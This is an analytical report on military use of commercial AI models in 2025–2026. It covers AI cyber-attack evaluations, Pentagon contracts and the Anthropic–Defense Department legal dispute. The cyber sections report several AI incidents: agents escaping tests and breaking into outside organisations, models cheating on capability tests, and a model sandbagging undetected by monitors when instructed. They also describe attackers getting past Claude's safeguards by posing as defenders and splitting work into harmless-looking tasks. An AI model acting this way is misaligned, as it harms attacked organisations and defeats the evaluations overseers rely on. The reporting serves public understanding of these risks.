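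This comes close to OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, that a model can attack a hardened target with a new strategy when given only a general goal. But the network was less hardened than its designers intended, because a setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute will correct the error and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

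The testers had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Automatic defences were running, but no security staff were watching. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations now, did not rely on cloud services. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

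### From a test score to a military operation

A military cyber operation begins well before the stage that these simulations cover. Attackers must first decide which of an enemy's systems matter, learn what equipment and software those systems use, and find a way in. In the institute's simulations, the models started inside the network or close to it, with a target already chosen for them. Military equipment may also run on specialised software that a model has rarely seen in training, and some of that equipment has no internet connection.

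The attacker must then avoid detection, perhaps for months, until the access is needed. There is much less evidence that models are improving at this. Astra succeeded on 52 percent of Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. None of the institute's simulations included a human security team, and the ability to capture a network in 15 hours is less useful if defenders notice the intrusion and disconnect the network before then.

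Commanders also need to know what an attack will achieve, when it will take effect and whether it will spread. They have to coordinate it with other forces and decide whether using it now is worth losing access to the target later. A model might help with this planning, but the tests do not measure how well. Danzig's point about assimilation applies here, because an armed force that cannot fit a high-scoring model into its intelligence and command work will gain little from it.

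There is still some evidence that the skill carries over from simulations to real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during misconfigured tests. Help Net Security reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. These incidents make it hard to argue that the models succeed only in artificial environments, but they do not show what a model could do against a military network, because nobody had chosen the targets for their strong defences.

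### The lower-bound problem

A model that succeeds in a fair test can do the task under the conditions of that test, which include the model's version, tools, token budget and safeguards, and the target's defences. Another user might get better results from the same model by giving it better tools, more computing power or some human guidance, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. According to Engadget, the institute believes the Astra models' real capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported.

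A failure on a test shows much less than a success. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, and a newer version completed it in May. AISI also found that raising compute limits changed which tasks models could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model under different compute limits and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

Nuclear breakout estimates have the opposite bias from AI tests. They assume ideal conditions and so give the shortest possible time, whereas an AI test gives the least that a model can do. A cautious government can plan around a breakout estimate as it stands, but it has to add a margin to a cyber score, and there is no formula for setting its size.

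Safety precautions can make the margin larger. In an earlier test, the institute gave agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the classifiers to measure the agents' underlying capability. OpenAI says investigators identified 19 events in which agents acted outside the test's limits, two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time of Zero Energy, the institute was running the tests without internet access. This restriction protects outsiders, but a hostile state would have no reason to adopt it.

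A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do this, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. But it means that a low score is not enough to rule out a capability, even when evaluators can inspect the model's reasoning.

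Even the lower bound can be too high if the test is flawed. One of Astra's scores was inflated because it remembered an old browser flaw, and the setup error made Zero Energy easier than intended. The institute has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as count its successes. The reading takes more work as runs grow longer, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens.

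A well-run test can justify a statement such as "this version took over this network in 12 of 12 runs, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network". It cannot establish the chance of success against a particular ministry or air-defence system, or show the most that a better-funded user could achieve. It also provides little evidence about an adversary's models, because testers depend on a lab to give them access and switch off the safeguards.

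### Espionage without the lab's consent

In November 2025, before any model had completed the institute's network attacks, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. The company said it had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

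The attackers did not need Claude's weights or Anthropic's permission. According to Anthropic, they told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They connected it to ordinary security tools and let it do 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

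Outside security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's report. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that normally let other defenders check such a report, and did not explain in any detail how it had measured Claude's share of the work. It also sells AI for cyber defence, so it had some interest in presenting the threat as new and serious. China denied involvement. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude ran most of the operation, though it is much easier to believe that a hostile group used a commercial model in real intrusions against its developer's wishes.

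If so, the autonomous tests leave out a route to military use. People supplied the targets and judgement that Claude lacked, so a model that could not have finished The Last Ones alone was still useful to them. Help Net Security notes that the institute's Zero Energy tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For an intelligence service with skilled staff, that help may matter more than what a model can do alone.

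Labs have made this kind of misuse harder since then. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside organisations looked for methods that would reliably defeat Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it then tried to block. But the campaign that Anthropic described depended on many small requests that each looked innocent, so safeguards have to catch the pattern across them. Safeguards also protect only models that a company keeps on its own servers. No company can close the account of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and in mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

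## How the Pentagon put commercial models to military use, 2025 to 2026

The spies in Anthropic's report reached Claude through customer accounts, while the US Department of Defense obtained it and several competing models by contract. By early 2026 the department was running Claude on classified networks and, by most accounts, using it in a war. It then had to replace Claude with other models, and the dates are rare evidence of how long such a change takes.

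### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. The department did not specify the missions. The contracts total at most $800 million, a little over half a percent of the department's 2025 research budget. It could pay so little because the companies' investors and customers had already paid for the models.

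The contracts stayed hidden for 14 months, until a freedom of information lawsuit forced the department to release more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

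Under all four agreements, the labs could also receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. In return, they would advise the department on its AI strategy, describe what their next models were likely to do and join its staff in simulated crises. The department hoped to use this exchange to refine the models repeatedly for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It was therefore buying some of the labs' staff time and methods as well as access to their models. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allowed the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

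The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the department should rely on independent assessments. Her objection is strong when the department is judging whether a model is safe to use. But the labs know much more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do, so excluding them would leave the department with less information for planning.

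### Classified networks and Maven

Security officials must approve software before anyone can run it on a classified network. Anthropic was well ahead of its competitors in getting this approval. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief by Harris and Cho, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. The July 2025 contracts therefore expanded a conversion of commercial models to military use that was already a year old. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in February 2026 ChatGPT still lacked the clearance for top secret work that Claude had.

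Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reuters report *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026).

Claude's most important military use was inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates. Maven is the department's main platform for organising intelligence, and analysts use it to find and view satellite images, drone footage and other data. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, reports that Maven's data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

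This arrangement was much like the Palantir demonstration that Trusilo and Danks described, but with real users and secret data. Palantir's platform already had data connections and military users, so Anthropic did not have to create either. But the integration went well beyond connecting a chatbot. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software if it lost Claude.

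### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A model that often refuses military requests is of limited use to an army, even on an approved network. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes when The Intercept tested it for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A company can loosen these restrictions for chosen customers, as OpenAI did with Astra for approved cyber defenders.

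The records include a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not describe the requests the models should accept. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number.

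OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson said that the department proposed the language in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract does not contain it. A department spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document gives some reason for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The government promised the correct document but gave no date. OpenAI's later agreement of 27 February, which allowed its models onto classified networks, has a section with the same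 heading, but the government redacted all the text under it.

The department clearly asked for such a model, since OpenAI acknowledged the request in its denial. It is unproven that OpenAI agreed, and both parties' denials outweigh a confirmation its author has since retracted. But the denials concern the wording of a contract, not how often the models on military networks refuse requests, and neither party has published a refusal rate.

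Albergotti's sources said that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models for the department. OpenAI, by contrast, was then offering it the same ChatGPT that civilians used, with the standard safeguards. That offer was for GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, so it does not rule out OpenAI developing different models for classified networks.

### GenAI.mil

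GenAI.mil gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models for everyday work. It opened around December 2025, with Google's Gemini as an early model. By 1 May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Pentagon figures in TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*.

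Tens of millions of prompts is not many for so many users. It averages between 15 and 77 prompts each over five months, or one every two to ten days. Use was probably uneven, with a small group of heavy users and a large number who tried the portal a few times.

OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the portal. It joined 203 days later, on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI had offered its ordinary product, so changes to the model probably account for little of the delay. Approvals, contract terms and connection to the department's systems seem more likely causes.

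### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 13 February that they had used Claude in the operation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to To Vima, which carried the Journal's article, the military had access to Claude through Palantir, and the Department of Defense declined to comment.

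Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) added that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. The military had earlier used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Doing the same in the raid would be a modest role, and nothing public shows that Claude did more. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, who may have been the same people.

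The evidence that Claude was used in the Iran war is better. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war a week after it began on 28 February. On 17 March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations. This is the closest that a named official has come to confirming Claude's use in the war.

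Accounts of what Claude did there still come from unnamed sources. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes one who said Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and highlight patterns. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "target identification". The two descriptions are compatible, because sifting reports is part of finding targets.

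Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said AI was doing work that had once taken days, though a person remained involved. His figure is not official, and he did not separate Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software or of additional analysts, so it is weak evidence of how much military power Claude added.

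Even Anthropic had little idea how the military was using its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played any part in a strike on the first day of the war that, according to The Intercept, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor how well these privately owned systems perform, and notes that the department has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems. If neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can trace a model's effect on a strike, a foreign observer has even less information to work with.

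### How long it took to replace Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk the same day. The Pentagon therefore had to replace Anthropic's model while using it in the war that followed.

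| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders the six-month phase-out |
| 6 March | 7 | first memo sets a limit of 180 days, ending 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | second memo restarts the 180 days, now ending 29 September |
| 1 May | 63 | department announces deals with other companies for classified networks |
| 21 May | 83 | Air Force issues its own removal order |
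| 10 September | 195 | senior official says about 90 percent has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | department says it has stopped using Anthropic products |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports the two memos and the Air Force order. The 90 percent figure refers to the military's classified systems and comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The department gave its statement of completion to the BBC and to MeriTalk, which published it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

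Replacement took 220 days, a little over seven months, from the president's order to the official end of use. It took 213 days from the first memo and 186 from the second. The department reached Michael's 90 percent mark 195 days after the order.

These figures measure how long it takes to change suppliers in a system already adapted to a commercial model. Maven was running, its data was connected and its users were trained. The replacement companies had held prototype contracts since July 2025, and OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Trump's order. An armed force starting with none of this would have much more to do, so the 220 days are weak evidence of how long first adoption takes.

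They are also a poor measure of technical difficulty. The department announced completion six days after its final deadline, so the deadline probably set the pace. Some users delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency expected a settlement before the deadline. Paperwork also took time, and the Air Force took 49 days after the second memo to issue an order of less than a page.

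New suppliers were not ready immediately either. The department announced its May agreements with seven companies, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as an eighth. But a Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that only some of the companies had active contracts and that the rest would get formal ones later.

The change may have been less complete than the dates suggest. Michael did not define his 90 percent, which could refer to users, programs or computing use. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", whereas the BBC's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and the department was still using it in intelligence work and in operations against Iran the week before the department announced that it had stopped. Both accounts could be right if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some users kept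 access to Claude. But Michael had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic, and the BBC's sources included contractors and former officials who may have had interests of their own.

Asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities" or supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about his CNBC interview. This is a narrower claim than the October statement. The department had probably ended Claude's main military uses by early October, but it is less certain that nobody there used it afterwards.

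The replacement also disrupted some work. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose agents they had built. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he published no comparison of the models' accuracy or of the time analysts needed. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the department had recovered the capability it had in February or had only stopped using one supplier.

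Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months now looks too long for the department as a whole, although some individual systems may have needed that long. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, however, told the BBC that the delay showed that these models are not "plug and play". Although a civilian could change such software in minutes, seven months is fast for replacing a component of a system that helps choose targets, if the new models work as well.

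### Is adoption the bottleneck?

If Richard Danzig is right about assimilation, access to a good model is worth little by itself. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar argument from the history of electrification. They hold that general-purpose technologies transform armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain most. Pruet and colleagues describe one likely reason for such a delay. Factories first used electricity to directly replace their central source of mechanical power, and the people running them did not yet understand how best to use it. On this view, an army that adds a chatbot to its existing paperwork has so far gained little of the possible benefit.

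Military officials' complaints support the argument. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox and had no API through which other programs could use its models. The official also could not build agents on it, although the department had claimed hundreds of thousands of agents there four months earlier. Perhaps access varied between offices, or the official wanted agents that could act in other systems. Either way, a large number of agents does not show that staff have the tools they need. The 203-day wait before ChatGPT joined the portal also supports the argument.

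The military was using Claude in the Iran war within eight months of the July 2025 contracts, and people familiar with the work told the BBC that users saw it as a critical tool for sorting information. Some staff delayed giving it up despite a direct order, which is fairly good evidence that it helped.

Small teams have reported large gains too. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Another of the team's agents cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's successes and gave no error rates. His account also partly supports Danzig, because the gains came after technical staff visited the unit and learned how it worked.

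The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different parts of the military. Adoption was quick where analysts already worked in Maven, with connected data and a clear task, but slow on ordinary office networks, where models had no access to people's files or messages. Ding and Dafoe's argument concerns a much larger change, in which an armed force reorganises itself around the technology. Faster sorting of reports in Iran does not refute that argument, just as an early electric motor in a steam-era factory would not have shown that electrification was complete.

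But a rival can face a stronger opponent before that reorganisation is complete. If a model substantially speeds up the choice of targets, it could affect the first week of a war even if most of the department still lacks a usable chatbot. The adoption argument is therefore a better guide to how AI will change military power over decades than to how much latent capability a country could use this year. An estimate of what a country could use this year needs to cover the platforms that would receive a model as well as the lab that makes it. A country with a working equivalent of Maven could put a new model to use much sooner than one with equally good models that still had to connect its data and train its analysts.

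## Who decides on military use: Anthropic against the Department of Defense

The Pentagon gave up Claude because it and Anthropic could not agree on who would set the limits on how Claude could be used. A similar question had come up four years earlier in Ukraine, where a private company limited a service that an army was using in war.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells internet access through its Starlink satellite network. It switched the service on in Ukraine soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, when a Ukrainian minister asked Musk online for help. Hospitals and households used it, and the army came to depend on it for communications and for flying drones. A military unit needed only a terminal to use this civilian service, but SpaceX still controlled where the satellites provided a signal.

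The best-known restriction concerned Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the peninsula during a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Isaacson accepted the correction. The drones had no signal in either account, but refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing it during an attack.

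In July 2025, Reuters reported that, according to three people familiar with the order, Musk had Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine in September 2022 while Ukrainian troops were advancing, and at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A third restriction is undisputed. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

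In 2023 the US government bought the right to make some of the decisions that Musk had been making alone. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in 2022 to pay for the service, and in June 2023 the department confirmed that it was buying Starlink access for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. But these were only a small share of the terminals in Ukraine, and SpaceX still ran the satellites. Musk also said that military work belonged on Starshield, a separate SpaceX network for government customers.

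### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's contracts limited military use from the start. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two rulings on the dispute. The Department of Defense had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for these models was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without human control.

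In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave different reasons for each limit in emails to Emil Michael at the Pentagon. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models would make the legal problem worse.

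Department of Defense spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The disagreement was therefore less about any planned operation than about whether a supplier could prohibit these uses in a contract. Michael also made a practical complaint, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a military customer could reasonably object, although the exception would have loosened the policy.

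The talks nearly succeeded. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei a draft that required only one more change. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the department wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on bulk data collection. "Only as permitted under" suggests that some law must allow the collection, while "in accordance with" suggests that it is enough to break no law. The two phrases could therefore give opposite answers where no law addresses the collection. By the time Michael sent the draft, Hegseth had already signed the papers declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

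### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth had met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

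Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. They do if the danger is sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war. They are easier to reconcile if the danger is that a supplier the department depends on might refuse to cooperate, because the government could then sensibly consider either taking control of the supply or finding another one.

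The Act probably would not have worked. Anthropic already made Claude Gov, and the department wanted the same product on different terms. Commerce Department regulations generally let a company reject a priority order from a customer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, though officials could have ordered it to accept anyway. An order to train a model that refused less would also have raised the unsettled question of whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product. The department would also have relied on reluctant engineers to do the work well, and it might have struggled to tell whether they were stalling or had tried and failed.

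Hegseth never issued an order, so no court had to decide whether the government can compel a frontier lab, and the question is still open. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted, and repeated that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Trump's order against Anthropic came the next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, and showed that the government could exclude a frontier lab.

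### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went further than the president's. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes, which split the dispute between two courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the wider procurement law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while Anthropic brought its other claims in an ordinary trial court in California.

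| | Defence statute (section 3252) | Procurement statute (section 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
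| Ruling | unlawful (27 August) | lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | blocked | in force |

Michael gave the reasoning in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He added that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

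The government's central technical claim turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed Claude Gov model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government produced nothing to contradict them. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By the summer the government was making a narrower argument, that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model and that the tests would miss them. In a court filing quoted by Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic called this a designation "in search of a justification".

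### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked all three government actions. Her order did not require the department to use Claude and left the second designation in place, so the department could continue replacing Claude. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. To prove such retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was enough to explain why it acted.

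Lin rejected this for several reasons. The limits had been in place for about two years, during which the department had praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. The announcements came the day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance". The department also kept negotiating afterwards, which she took to mean that officials were willing to do business with Anthropic once they had made an example of it.

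She then held that the defence statute did not cover Anthropic's conduct. Congress had passed it to deal with hidden threats such as counterfeit parts and malicious code, and it applies only when there is an adversary. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

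Anthropic received no notice of the factual case against it before the designation took effect. Lin held that this denied the company due process, because the government had shown no emergency and a hearing could have corrected the mistake about remote control. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to military customers. Lin said the department could pick whichever AI supplier it liked. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

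### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A panel of the D.C. Circuit had already refused, on 8 April, to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the panel's reasoning, which weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reviewed its decision and upheld it in June.

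On 25 September the panel ruled for the government, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The case depended mostly on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit it to hostile acts. The majority thought it could also mean to arrange, operate or control something, with no suggestion of bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline some tasks, because the training controls what the product does. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

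The majority then had to find that the manipulation created a risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and to the dispute over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

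Some of this evidence looks weak beside the record in California. The refusals that the government cited there came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. According to Lin, the usage policy for Claude Gov was a contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Neither ruling identifies a refusal by Claude Gov that disrupted a military task. But the majority was deciding whether the secretary's fear was reasonable, which takes much less evidence than showing that the harm was likely.

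The two courts drew opposite conclusions on the constitutional claims from much the same events. The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and had kept seeking a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he tied the designation to the contract term before Amodei publicly refused it. But Michael, in his own memorandum, counted Anthropic's behaviour in the press as part of the risk. The refusal is also a better explanation for the department dropping Claude than for the housing finance regulator having to drop it too, or for Hegseth trying to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those wider orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation.

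The majority also accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available. It reasoned that checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose a complete break. The majority doubted that the label did much damage, noting reports that Anthropic's valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Both figures could be right, because a company can lose much of its government business while its other sales grow quickly.

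### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she argued that "or otherwise manipulate", a general phrase at the end of a list of hostile acts, should cover only similar acts, meaning deliberate subversion or deception. Otherwise, the earlier words in the list would be almost redundant. She warned that any contractor who enforced a lawful restriction in good faith would have to give in to the secretary or risk being officially designated a threat to national security.

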